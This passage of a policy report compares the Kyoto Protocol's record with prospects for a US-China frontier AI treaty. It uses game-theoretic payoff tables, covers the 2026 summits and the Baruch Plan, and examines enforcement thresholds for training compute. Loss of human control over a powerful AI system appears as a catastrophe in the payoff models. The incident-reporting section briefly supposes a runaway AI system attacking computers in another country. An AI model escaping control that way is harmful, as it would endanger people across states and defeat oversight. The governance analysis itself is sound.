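| Outcome | Actual improvements that the model predicted | Predicted improvements that happened |
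|---|---|---|
| Behavioural change (Oslo-Seattle) | 72% | 89% |
| Problem-solving (Oslo-Seattle) | 55% | 75% |
| Compliance (International Regimes Database) | 80% | 41% |
| Problem change (International Regimes Database) | 82% | 50% |

The model's success in predicting improvements is less impressive in the larger database, where it correctly predicted most of them partly because it predicted improvement so often. About two-thirds of its errors there were too optimistic.

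The model's failure to identify declines is also less conclusive than it sounds, because only one of the four tests, the test of problem change in the larger database, contained any declines.

A list of conditions for success is a poor guide to why a working regime fell apart. The conditions may have been missing for years while the regime worked, or the regime may have declined because of something the datasets don't record, such as a change of government in an important member state. To diagnose a decline, an analyst has to find out what changed beforehand and trace how it affected the members. The datasets are more useful for suggesting where to look.

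### What happened to the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol is a good case for these methods because scholars have applied nearly all six explanations to it. In December 1997, industrialised countries agreed to cut their emissions of six greenhouse gases to an average of 5.2 per cent below the 1990 level between 2008 and 2012. The European Union agreed to cut its emissions by 8 per cent, the United States by 7 per cent, and Canada and Japan by 6 per cent, while Russia only had to stay at its 1990 level. Countries could meet their targets partly by buying allowances from one another or by paying for projects in developing countries, which had no targets of their own.

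In July 1997, five months before the conference, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that limited American emissions without requiring action from developing countries, or that would seriously harm the American economy. The Clinton administration signed the protocol but never asked the Senate to approve it, and President Bush rejected it in 2001. To take effect, the protocol needed ratification by 55 countries, including industrialised countries that had produced 55 per cent of the industrialised countries' total emissions in 1990. Without the United States, it depended on Russia, which ratified in November 2004.

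Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall plus 30 per cent in the next period, and lost the right to sell allowances. But any member could leave with a year's notice. Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, gave notice in December 2011, and its withdrawal took effect a year later, just before the first period ended. Its environment minister, Peter Kent, estimated the cost of complying at about C$14 billion.

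Every country that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol complied with it. *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) reports that only nine of the 36 countries that took full part emitted more than their targets allowed, and those nine covered the difference with allowances and credits. Together, the members' emissions averaged 2.4 billion tonnes a year below their targets.

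Most of that surplus came from luck. Industry in Eastern Europe had collapsed after 1990, which left countries such as Russia and Ukraine with targets far above their emissions. This "hot air" amounted to about 2.2 billion tonnes a year. If the United States and Canada had taken part, the surplus would have been about 1 billion tonnes smaller. Shishlov and colleagues conclude that neither removing the hot air nor including the two countries would have caused a collective breach on its own. Simply adding the two effects, however, turns the surplus into a shortfall of 0.8 billion tonnes. Collective compliance was overdetermined, so a researcher who removed one piece of luck at a time would think that neither had mattered.

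### Did Kyoto cut emissions?

Researchers who estimated what emissions would have been without the protocol have reached different answers.

Aichele and Felbermayr (2011), in *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations*, studied 40 countries between 1995 and 2007. They used membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which countries would commit to Kyoto targets, because countries that accept targets may be the ones that would have cut emissions anyway. Members of the court were more likely to commit, but membership should have no direct effect on emissions. They estimated that Kyoto reduced carbon dioxide emissions within the committed countries by about 7 per cent.

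Those countries' carbon footprints, which include the emissions from making the goods they import, did not fall. The ratio of imported to domestic emissions rose by about 17 percentage points. This suggests that the protocol moved emissions to countries without targets, a problem known as carbon leakage. A weakness of the method is that governments that join international courts may also be more inclined to adopt climate policies, whether or not they have signed a climate treaty.

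*The Kyoto protocol* (Maamoun, 2019) compared industrialised countries with a "No-Kyoto" scenario built from synthetic controls. Emissions in ratifying countries were about 7 per cent lower than in that scenario, according to Climate Foresight's *Yes, it was a success*.

Almer and Winkler think estimated effects of 7 to 10 per cent are spurious. Emissions in developing countries were already growing much faster than in rich ones before 1997, so a comparison that ignores this will attribute to Kyoto a gap that was widening anyway. They built a separate synthetic control for each of 15 Western countries, sometimes from countries without targets and sometimes from American states, whose emissions had followed a more similar path. They found no significant and lasting effect in any of them. The method did detect the effect of the Soviet collapse on Poland's emissions, but that was a much larger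 shock, and the method could easily miss a cut of a few per cent in one country.

The newest estimate is the highest. In *International environment agreements and emissions reduction*, Nguyen, Ngo and Tiwari (2026) allowed for the different years in which countries ratified and found that ratification lowered carbon dioxide emissions by about 9 per cent. But they counted countries such as China, which ratified without accepting a target, as if the protocol bound them too. They also wrote that every country had ratified, although the United States never did. Their figure is therefore weak evidence of the targets' effect.

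| Study | Estimated effect of Kyoto |
|---|---|
| Aichele and Felbermayr | Domestic emissions 7% lower, carbon footprints unchanged |
| Maamoun | Emissions about 7% lower |
| Almer and Winkler | No significant lasting effect in 15 Western countries |
| Nguyen and colleagues | About 9% lower after ratification, with or without a target |

A modest cut in domestic emissions seems more likely than none, though leakage may have cancelled much of it. Either way, the effect on the climate was small. If the committed countries produced 30 per cent of the world's emissions, a 7 per cent cut would have lowered the world total by about 2 per cent. Meanwhile, according to the think tank IEDM, the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by 53 per cent between 1990 and 2012.

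### Six explanations for Kyoto

Kyoto failed because the United States stayed out, Canada left, and emissions kept growing in countries that had no targets, rather than through cheating. Each of the six explanations predicts something about these events that the others do not.

| Explanation | What it predicts that the others do not |
|---|---|
| Malign problem | High-cost states resist deep cuts even after negotiators change the rules. |
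| Bargaining and enforcement | States want a deal but stall over shares, or leave when breaking the rules costs less than keeping them. |
| No leader | The regime collapses when the strongest state leaves, unless others take over its role. |
| Lost legitimacy | States that object to an unfair rule come back once it is gone, even if cutting emissions costs them as much as before. |
| Capture | Lobbying changes what governments do, against the public interest. |
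| Bad design | A better rule was available that the states able to block it would have accepted. |

The simplest version of the leadership explanation fits Kyoto poorly. After Bush rejected the protocol, the European Union kept it alive and helped win Russia over by backing its bid to join the World Trade Organization. A coalition could therefore replace the United States well enough to bring the treaty into force. But it couldn't get the United States or China to accept limits, so it remains plausible that Kyoto had leaders who weren't strong enough.

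Legitimacy is harder to judge because the Senate objected to both unfairness and cost. Its resolution is about equally likely whichever mattered more, so it barely helps to decide between them. Later events are more informative. The Paris Agreement dropped Kyoto's exemption, yet the United States has left it twice, and President Trump again called the terms unfair. This suggests that removing the exemption would not have been enough to win US support for Kyoto, but it is not decisive, because different politicians were in charge and the United States also joined Paris twice.

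Fairness probably mattered more to developing countries. In 1995, governments had agreed that the coming talks would place no new commitments on these countries, which argued that rich countries had caused most of the problem and should act first. That belief helps to explain why the treaty included the exemption. The exemption also suited developing countries' economic interests, so the evidence doesn't show how much of their position came from principle.

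In talking points prepared in 2001 for a meeting with the Global Climate Coalition, an industry lobby, State Department staff credited the group's advice with contributing to Bush's decision. This is striking but inconclusive evidence for capture, because officials have reason to flatter their visitors and the Senate had shown its opposition four years earlier. Companies may well have influenced the senators too. In any case, a lobby that keeps a state out of a regime changes that state's preferences, which makes the problem more malign, but it does not capture the regime itself.

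Many of the criticisms of Kyoto's design are correct, and the flaws help to explain why compliance meant so little. The 1990 baseline created the hot air, and the protocol did nothing to penalise outsiders. But it is hard to find a better rule that the necessary states would have accepted. Targets for developing countries might have satisfied part of the Senate's demand, but those countries would have refused them. Trade restrictions might have put pressure on the United States, but governments that were struggling to agree on targets probably would not have started a trade conflict with the world's largest economy. Tighter targets for Russia would have removed the hot air, but also much of Russia's reason to ratify, and the protocol could not have taken effect without Russia.

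The enforcement explanation is strongest for Canada. Canada would have faced the penalty only in a later period that it was free not to join, and it withdrew when staying would have required an expensive purchase of allowances. The withdrawal doesn't explain why Canada missed its target, since the Conservative government had given up on the target years earlier, but it does show that the rules couldn't keep a state from leaving once it had changed its mind. The evidence is therefore consistent with Barrett's version of the explanation, in which the main difficulty is getting states to join and stay, but not with the version that expects widespread cheating by members.

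Haggling did delay the Kyoto Protocol. Talks in The Hague collapsed in November 2000, largely because the United States and the European Union disagreed over how much credit countries should get for their forests. But the Senate would still have had to approve a deal, so better bargaining alone would probably not have brought the United States into the protocol.

The malign-problem explanation also passes its test, since states facing high costs continued to resist after the Paris Agreement changed the rules. But Paris is weak evidence, because a treaty that lets governments choose their own targets might produce small cuts even on an easier problem.

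The most plausible account combines the malign problem with weak incentives to take part. Cutting emissions was expensive, most of the benefit went to other countries, and a state could avoid the cost by staying out or leaving. Neither factor is enough to explain the failure alone, because few states would have needed a penalty for staying out if cuts had been cheap, and a large enough penalty might have persuaded even reluctant states to join.

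Critics most often wish that the United States had joined the Kyoto Protocol. According to Shishlov and colleagues' figures, the United States and Canada together exceeded their Kyoto targets by roughly 1 billion tonnes a year. If both had met their targets through domestic cuts, the world's fossil-fuel emissions in 2012 would still have been nearly 50 per cent above their 1990 level. Limits on China, whose emissions more than doubled between 2000 and 2012, would have made a bigger difference, but China would not have accepted them in 1997.

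## What kind of problem frontier AI poses between states

Scholars assessed the Kyoto Protocol with years of emissions data. No comparable treaty limits frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), so analysts have to classify the problem before they know how any talks will end. Hindsight therefore can't bias their classification, as it may have biased the malignity scores for environmental problems. But analysts have to guess what the main governments want, and their guesses differ.

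### One race, four games

Suppose states A and B each decide whether to restrain their AI developers or let them race. If both restrain them, each state gets 50 from slower, safer progress. If only one races, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. If both race, one gets 80 and the other gets 20. Racing may also cause a catastrophe, such as people losing control of a powerful system, in which case each state would lose 100, whoever caused it. The risk is 50% higher when both race than when only one does, because hurried developers cut more corners.

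The table shows one state's expected payoffs under different beliefs. The danger is the chance of catastrophe when one state races alone.

| What the state believes | Both restrain | It races alone | It restrains alone | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger 10%, even chance of winning | 50 | 70 | 10 | 35 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Danger 40%, even chance of winning | 50 | 40 | −20 | −10 | Assurance |
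| Danger 40%, even chance, prize of 120 | 50 | 80 | −20 | 10 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Danger 10%, 90% chance of winning | 50 | 70 | 10 | 59 | Deadlock |

In the first row, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) argues that frontier AI plausibly has this structure. A developer or state can take a decisive lead if its rivals hold back, and has to keep up or become obsolete if they accelerate.

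In the second row, the danger is high enough that a state races only if it expects its rival to. Dasdan cites a 2024 paper by Katzke and Futerman, who call a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) a trust dilemma of this kind. The remedy is then reassurance, and analysts in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* (2026) treat distrust as the obstacle.

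A state stops wanting to race alone when the danger exceeds the extra value of winning divided by the loss from a catastrophe. Here that threshold is (80 − 50)/100, or 30 per cent. If a government considered the catastrophe ten times as bad, the threshold would fall to 3 per cent. A bigger prize raises the threshold, so the third row is a Prisoner's Dilemma again despite the greater danger.

The last row is Deadlock, because a state that is confident of winning prefers a race to mutual restraint. At a danger of 10 per cent, a state prefers the race once it puts its chance of winning above 75 per cent. Both states can believe their chances are that high, although at least one of them must be wrong.

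Even states that prefer restraint may disagree about its terms. If state A is ahead of state B, they could freeze development at once or let B catch up first.

| Outcome | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze now | 60 | 40 |
| Let B catch up, then freeze | 45 | 55 |
| Both race | 35 | 35 |

Both deals are better than racing, so this is a bargaining problem, which can arise on top of a Prisoner's Dilemma or an assurance game. China has reason to see a freeze as a way to preserve the American lead. A social media account affiliated with Chinese state television has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise (Thorbecke, 2026, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*).

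### Leicht's case against a treaty

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht says he thinks treaty advocates mistake AI for a coordination problem, in which experts could find an agreement that satisfies everyone's interests. He doubts that one exists, because no leading AI power has a real incentive to support terms that the others could accept.

The United States builds most frontier models and controls much of the supply of advanced chips, so an agreement without it would achieve little. But if Americans wanted stricter rules for AI, Congress or state legislatures could write them without a treaty. The US government might want other things from foreign governments, such as military bases or help with export controls, but not more AI regulation. Leicht therefore expects bilateral deals at most.

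He thinks China can't lead the effort either, because countries that joined a Chinese plan could lose access to American chips and models. Middle powers have little to bargain with, and the two leading countries may suspect them of proposing limits in order to catch up. Both leading countries would also have something to lose by letting outsiders check their most secret systems.

Leicht's second argument is that governments disagree about how much AI matters. At the end of the Biden administration, the United States announced a plan to sort countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips. The plan put India and part of the European Union in the second tier. Leicht argues that their foreign ministries would have contested their placement if they had understood what was at stake, but they did little.

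He concludes that states will probably act only after a shock, and then narrowly. One of his examples is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The victors of the First World War kept building warships for years after it ended, and stopped only when Britain could no longer afford to continue and the United States needed few more ships. He thinks the best model may be the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme, which dealt with one danger from one country and won Chinese and Russian support, though it did not last.

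Chatham House, the British think tank, also expects serious cooperation to begin only in a crisis. Its analysis repeats several of Leicht's points and cites his other work, so it is only partly independent support. It calls the situation a "geopolitical deadlock", but its explanation also fits a Prisoner's Dilemma. It describes superintelligence as a prize for the winner and an existential risk for the loser, and a state that mainly fears losing might prefer no race to one it could lose.

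Leicht's argument is weakest on domestic law. An American law can slow American companies but not Chinese ones. If American officials fear what a Chinese laboratory might build in a hurry, they do want something on AI from Beijing, and only an agreement or coercion can get it.

Leicht's view has better historical support. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) found no clear case of great powers holding back an important weapon technology that had no substitute.

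### Does a shared danger make restraint self-interested?

Some authors reply that even the leading states should want restraint out of self-interest. Dasdan gives three reasons. A catastrophe would also harm whoever won the race. Nobody knows who would win, as the Chinese company DeepSeek showed in early 2025 when it released a model that rivalled American ones at reasoning. And a lead may not last, because rivals can steal a model or discover the same methods.

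Each reason changes a different number in the example. The first adds the danger to the winner's own payoff, the second reduces a state's confidence, and the third reduces the prize. If the prize were only 55, a lone racer would expect 45, so even a 10 per cent danger would be enough to make this an assurance game.

These arguments count strongly against Deadlock, but they don't show that restraint is in each state's interest whatever the other does. In the first row of the table, both states fear a catastrophe and prefer mutual restraint to a race, yet each still gains by racing. A shared danger rules out the Prisoner's Dilemma only when it is large compared with the prize.

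The game also depends on how serious governments believe the danger to be. Dasdan cites surveys in which substantial minorities of AI researchers saw a real chance of extremely bad outcomes, including human extinction, but concedes that leaders may discount such warnings or trust themselves to control the technology. By September 2026 the warnings had at least reached them. According to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two presidents' coming meeting.

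One unworried government may be enough to keep a race going. Suppose A puts the danger at 40 per cent and B puts it at 10 per cent. B races whatever A does. A would hold back if its partner were like-minded, but since it expects B to race, it races too, preferring the −10 from racing to the −20 from holding back alone. Stopping the race would require changing B's estimate of the danger or B's payoffs. Reassuring A about B's intentions wouldn't help, because A is right about them.

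### A score for coordination failures

Dasdan's framework, which first appeared in December 2025, is the most structured attempt to compare AI with other failures of cooperation. It has five conditions:

1. Several independent actors make their own choices.
2. Each can cooperate or defect, and defection harms the others.
3. Defection pays more than cooperation whatever the others do.
4. Everyone would be better off if all cooperated than if all defected.
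5. Enforcement faces serious obstacles.

Dasdan gave a computer-checked proof that universal defection is the only equilibrium of a single round when the third and fourth conditions hold. The proof can't establish that AI meets those conditions. In the revised version of November 2026, Dasdan argues only that AI plausibly meets them, and accepts that the problem may be one of assurance.

The framework also includes a "Tragedy Index". Dasdan grades each of the five conditions from low to extreme, converts the grades to 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000, and takes the geometric mean (the fifth root of their product). The grade for the third condition measures only how strong the incentive to defect is when others defect.

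| What Dasdan grades | Transformative AI | Climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Number and variety of actors | High | High |
| Harm that defection does to others | High | High |
| Incentive to defect when others do | Extreme | Medium |
| Loss from failing to cooperate | Extreme | Extreme |
| Obstacles to enforcement | Extreme | High |
| Index | 3,981 | 1,000 |

AI's score is four times that of climate change, a gap of only three grades. Lowering each of AI's "extreme" ratings by one step would make the two scores equal. Dasdan acknowledges that the ratings are one author's judgement. AI's high grade for the number of actors counts companies and users as well as states. If only the United States and China matter at the frontier, that grade might be low, and the index would fall to 1,585.

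A worse catastrophe also raises the index even when it makes cooperation easier, which is clear from another of Dasdan's results. Suppose two states repeat the game and agree to restrain until they detect a breach, after which both race for good. The agreement holds if

*G*/*v* ≤ *ψδ*/(1 − *δ*)

where *G* is the gain from one round of cheating, *v* is what mutual restraint is worth compared with a race, *ψ* is the chance of detecting a breach, and *δ* is how much a state values the next round compared with this one.

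| Danger | *G* | *v* | Detection needed if *δ* = 0.9 | Detection needed if *δ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 15 | 15% | Impossible |
| 20% | 10 | 30 | 4% | 33% |

Doubling the danger makes restraint much easier to sustain, because a state gains less by cheating and loses more in a race. The worrying case is in the right-hand column, where leaders think a single breach could decide the race. The next round then hardly matters to them, and at a danger of 10 per cent even certain detection would not stop them from cheating.

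Dasdan's checklist is therefore more useful than the index because it draws attention to the two payoffs that analysts most need to estimate, both of which the index obscures.

### How malign is it?

Underdal's dimensions distinguish sources of difficulty that a single score would combine. Nobody has coded frontier AI for the environmental datasets, so the scores below are rough judgements.

| Dimension | Between the United States and China | Between them and other states |
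|---|---|---|
| Incongruity | High, unless leaders think the danger is large | High |
| Asymmetry | Low to moderate | High |
| Cleavages | High, but not complete | Mixed |
| Uncertainty | Very high | Very high |

Incongruity works differently for frontier AI than for climate change, where most of the damage from a country's emissions falls on others. A state that loses control of a powerful AI system may suffer as much as anyone. Suppose a state gains 30 by racing but runs a 10 per cent chance of losing 100, for an expected net gain of 20. If its racing exposes nine other states to the same risk, the ten together have an expected net loss of 70. Once the chance of that loss exceeds 30 per cent, the racing state also expects to lose, and its interest no longer conflicts with the group's.

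The United States and China, the two leaders in frontier AI, both create the danger and suffer from it, which makes agreement easier than between an upstream polluter and its victims. But American chip controls give each side something different to protect. Most other states are exposed to a danger they don't create. Victims of pollution have sometimes paid the polluter to stop, but few governments can offer anything that Washington or Beijing wants badly enough. According to Chatham House, many developing countries care more about access to AI than about strict rules.

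Washington and Beijing also oppose each other on tariffs, rare earths and chip exports, but they agree on some issues. After their September summit, both said that Iran should keep its promise not to develop nuclear weapons and that no country should charge tolls on international waterways, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Thorbecke wants AI talks kept apart from the economic contest so that neither side uses safety as leverage. This would protect the talks from a trade dispute, but it would also rule out the kind of side payment that has rescued other agreements.

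Uncertainty may be the most serious of the four. Governments don't know how dangerous the next models will be or how large a lead they would bring, and what governments believe about both determines which strategic game they are playing. Chatham House points out that companies still do most of the technical evaluation of their own models and have commercial reasons to withhold what they find.

Breitmeier and colleagues called the combination of high malignity and high uncertainty "lethal". Their data came mostly from environmental regimes that states had already agreed to create, so they should not be used to estimate a success rate for AI. The data do suggest that research into the danger could help negotiators even if the conflict of interests stays the same.

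### Different harms, different problems

The harms AI can do don't all create the same problem between states. Emery-Xu and colleagues distinguish accidents, misuse, and structural risks, which arise when a technology changes the incentives around it.

| Issue | Closest type of problem | Whose behaviour matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of models that anyone can download | Weakest link | The least careful country with a capable model |
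| Loss of control over a frontier model | Prisoner's Dilemma or assurance | The few states that host leading developers |
| Military AI | Prisoner's Dilemma or Deadlock | Rival armed forces |
| Reporting incidents and agreeing on tests | Coordination | All states that take part |
| Sharing chips and economic gains | Bargaining | The leading states and those that depend on them |

Suppose three countries allow companies to publish capable models, with safeguards that stop 90, 80 and 20 per cent of misuse attempts. A criminal anywhere can download the third model, so the world's protection is close to 20 per cent, and improving the first country's rules would barely change it. A country can be the weakest link without having a frontier model. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how a small American drug company used AI to find 40,000 candidate toxic molecules in a few hours, some of them predicted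 to be far deadlier than the nerve agent VX.

Barrett's example of a weakest-link problem was smallpox. Rich countries paid for vaccination in poor ones, which works when the weakest country lacks money or skill. With AI, the weakest link may be a rich country that wants its companies' models to spread, and it would need a different incentive. The comparison also leaves out defence, since one country can protect others by finding a vaccine or repairing widely used software.

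Military AI is a harder case. Dasdan uses the war between Russia and Ukraine to illustrate the pressure to make drones more autonomous. Ukraine made about 2.2 million drones in 2024. By one account, about nine in ten strikes by exploding drones fail because the enemy jams the radio signal or the target is out of range, so each side gains from drones that can find their way without an operator. Dasdan doesn't argue that both armies would prefer a mutual limit, because in a war a limit may favour one of them, which would make the problem Deadlock.

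Incident reporting is closer to a coordination problem. If a runaway AI system in one country attacks computers in another, neither government wants the attack mistaken for an act of war. Each may prefer its own forms and tests, but both are better off with a common system than with none. Their incentives are not perfectly aligned, however, because reporting an accident reveals a weakness, so a government may prefer to keep quiet.

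### The talks of 2026

Washington and Beijing achieved their first results on the easiest of these issues. After a summit in September 2026, they announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which match almost word for word. But the White House said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese government still called it AI.

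Neither text limits what either country may build. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had also discussed superintelligence, but did not explain the term. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the same day Trump told other leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi wanted the two countries to address AI's security risks and keep it under human control.

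The most specific promise was that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in an interview with CNBC that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to this, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how it would work. The word "involved" covers both a soldier who approves each strike and one who switches on a drone and leaves it to choose its targets.

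These talks are some evidence against Leicht's view, since he wrote before them and saw little American interest in AI diplomacy. But he allowed that bilateral deals were possible, and this one required very little of either side. Even states in Deadlock may want a way to prevent accidents. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, set up their hotline in 1963 and continued the arms race. The channel is therefore compatible with every game in the table.

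What the two governments do next could tell the games apart.

| If the problem is mainly | The governments should |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Look hard for ways to detect and punish a breach |
| Assurance | Share what they fear and what precautions they take, and slow down once reassured |
| Deadlock | Refuse limits even on terms they could monitor |
| Bargaining | Agree that limits are needed but argue over who gives up what |

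According to BigGo Finance, the United States tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the Shenzhen meeting. This early sign is ambiguous because a state in Deadlock would tighten limits to win the race, while a state that wants a deal might do so to improve its bargaining position.

### A problem that changes during the talks

Even a correct classification may not last until a treaty is ready. Leicht's example is the European Union's AI Act, which began as a technical law on consumer products. As AI became more prominent, presidents and prime ministers took over from the specialists and reopened earlier compromises, and the law nearly failed. He expects the same in international talks, because each time a government realises how important AI is, it reconsiders what it wants.

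Expectations about AI can change a lot in a year. Dasdan cites a 2023 survey in which experts' combined forecast gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, if science continued without disruption. In a similar survey a year earlier, the date was 2060. Faster progress would leave more room for such shifts during negotiations. If AI began to improve twice as fast, a three-year negotiation would cover as much progress as six years did before.

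Faster progress can change the game in different directions. If it makes a catastrophe seem more likely, a Prisoner's Dilemma may become an assurance game. If it also makes the prize look bigger, the temptation to race may return, as in the third row of the first table. And if AI that speeds up research widens the leader's lead, the leader may become more confident of winning. In the example, a government that raises its chance of winning from 50 to 80 per cent, with the danger still at 10 per cent, expects 53 from a race and only 50 from mutual restraint. It would then reject a treaty it had good reason to want when the talks began.

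## What past failures imply for institutions governing frontier AI

Sceptics expect a treaty on frontier AI to fail because many earlier attempts to restrain powerful technologies failed. The R Street Institute's *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* calls bans and pauses "largely futile", because many nations would refuse them and no major power would hold back while its adversaries advanced. An essay from the Hoover Institution argues that efforts to ban a technology usually collapse once it becomes central to military power.

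An inference from past failures to AI can go wrong if it selects cases poorly, neglects successes, or assumes that AI shares whatever caused the old failures. The record looks bleaker if the list of cases starts with nuclear weapons than if it starts with chemical weapons. Even the Hoover essay cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as an example of how strong institutions can support a ban. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) counts successes as well as failures, and finds that states have sometimes limited weapons even during wars. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War*, which favours international limits on AI, points to the American and Soviet missile agreements of the 1970s, which did little to reduce arsenals but prepared the way for treaties that did.

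The sceptics' best evidence comes from the closest parallels to AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. But few technologies fit that description. If states had failed in all of five such cases, the true chance of success could still be as high as 45 per cent, because at that rate five failures in a row would happen about one time in twenty. After twenty straight failures, the upper limit would be about 14 per cent. Emery-Xu and colleagues still think a regime to stop dangerous AI from spreading, like the one for nuclear weapons, may be the necessary foundation, though it might work less well for AI.

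### What went wrong in 1946

The closest precedent is probably the American attempt to put atomic energy under international control. In March 1946 a group of experts that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer proposed an Atomic Development Authority. It would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous facility itself, because the group thought inspections alone would not be enough. Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's chief negotiator, presented a harsher version to the United Nations in June. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, Baruch added "immediate and certain" punishment that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto.

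Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, then discuss controls. The Security Council veto would stay. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet veto kept the plan from taking effect. Soviet scientists tested their first bomb in August 1949.

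This may have been a quarrel over terms, but neither side showed any inclination to change its position in six months of debate, and governments that want a deal usually try more than one timetable. Each side did ask the other to give ground first. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that Baruch wanted a survey of Soviet resources before the United States revealed anything comparable, so Washington could have learned Moscow's secrets and then walked away. Truman's commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, complained that the Soviet Union held only two cards and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to play. Gromyko's timetable was just as lopsided, since the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check on the Soviet Union. If the order of concessions was the obstacle, AI negotiators should trade small steps at the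 same time, for instance by opening one data centre each.

The plan also had an enforcement problem. Inspections thorough enough to convince Washington that Moscow had no secret programme would have exposed much else, and Stalin saw that exposure as a danger in itself. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine a monitoring scheme that could have satisfied both governments. Abolishing the veto would have helped little, because the only real sanction against a great power was war, and states could go to war without a vote. On this reading, the priority for AI is monitoring that reveals little beyond compliance, so that inspectors can confirm a data centre obeys the rules without seeing the models inside.

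A bleaker possibility is Deadlock, in which neither government wanted any deal the other could accept. In August 1945 Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years, and Zaidi and Dafoe think that by mid-1946 the administration was negotiating only for propaganda. Soviet cables complicate this explanation because they show that in November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies, though within the Security Council system, where he had a veto. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* cautions that his close attention to the talks doesn't mean he wanted them to succeed.

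The Wilson Center also reports that, forty years later, Gromyko had no doubt Stalin would have built a Soviet bomb whatever happened in the talks. But Gromyko added that Stalin knew Truman would keep the American weapons too. A leader who was willing to disarm only if the other side did, and was sure it would not, would have done the same. Distrust therefore explains the remark almost as well as Deadlock does. If Deadlock is the right reading, better inspection would have been pointless in 1946, and advocates of an AI treaty should try to change what leaders believe about the danger before drafting anything.

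Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure overdetermined. They think only very different circumstances could have saved the plan, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or equal military power on both sides. They also warn that this is a single case and that one large shock might have changed the outcome, so we can infer little from it about the odds for AI. Checking which of the old conditions still hold is more useful. Most of the comparisons below come from their list.

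| Condition | Atomic energy in 1946 | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Balance between the rivals | Only the United States had the bomb | American companies lead, but some Chinese models follow within months |
| What the rivals know about each other | Little | More |
| Visible danger | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | No comparable disaster |
| Commercial value | Unclear | Already large |
| Main developers | Governments | Private companies |
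| Military advantage from having more | Levels off once a state can retaliate after any attack | No obvious limit |

Rough parity and better information should make agreement on AI easier than it was in 1946. The other differences mostly make it harder.

### When controls stop working

Most proposals to limit frontier AI rely on controlling the chips that train it, because chips are easier to count than ideas. A treaty could ban training runs that take more than a set number of arithmetic operations, and proposed limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷.

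*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how low a computing limit can go before nobody can enforce it. Lower limits are harder to enforce because a violation takes fewer chips, which fit in a smaller building. Inspectors have to keep monitored chips from being used to break the rules, bring newly made chips under monitoring, and find existing chips that have been hidden. A control's enforcement breaking point is the computing threshold below which it can no longer do its part of this work.

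The table shows why size matters. The last column assumes each chip is equivalent to an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, and does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

| Hidden chips | Power use | What outsiders might notice | Time to reach 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large cooling plant | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers on a fairly small building | 29 days |
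| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hotels and hospitals | 290 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 8 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most facilities with 10,000 or more chips if nobody is hiding them, but that smaller ones are much harder to detect. One program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. If a state conceals its chips, even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 of them might escape notice.

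A limit of 10²⁷ operations therefore looks fairly safe for now, since 10,000 hidden chips would need about eight years to exceed it. However, 100,000 would need only about ten months. A limit of 10²⁴ is much weaker, because a thousand chips could exceed it in a month.

Even a computing limit that is safe now may not stay safe, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) cites estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If the number of chips needed fell as fast, a dangerous system that takes 100,000 chips today would take 10,000 in two years and 1,000 in four, by which time satellites would be of little use for detecting it.

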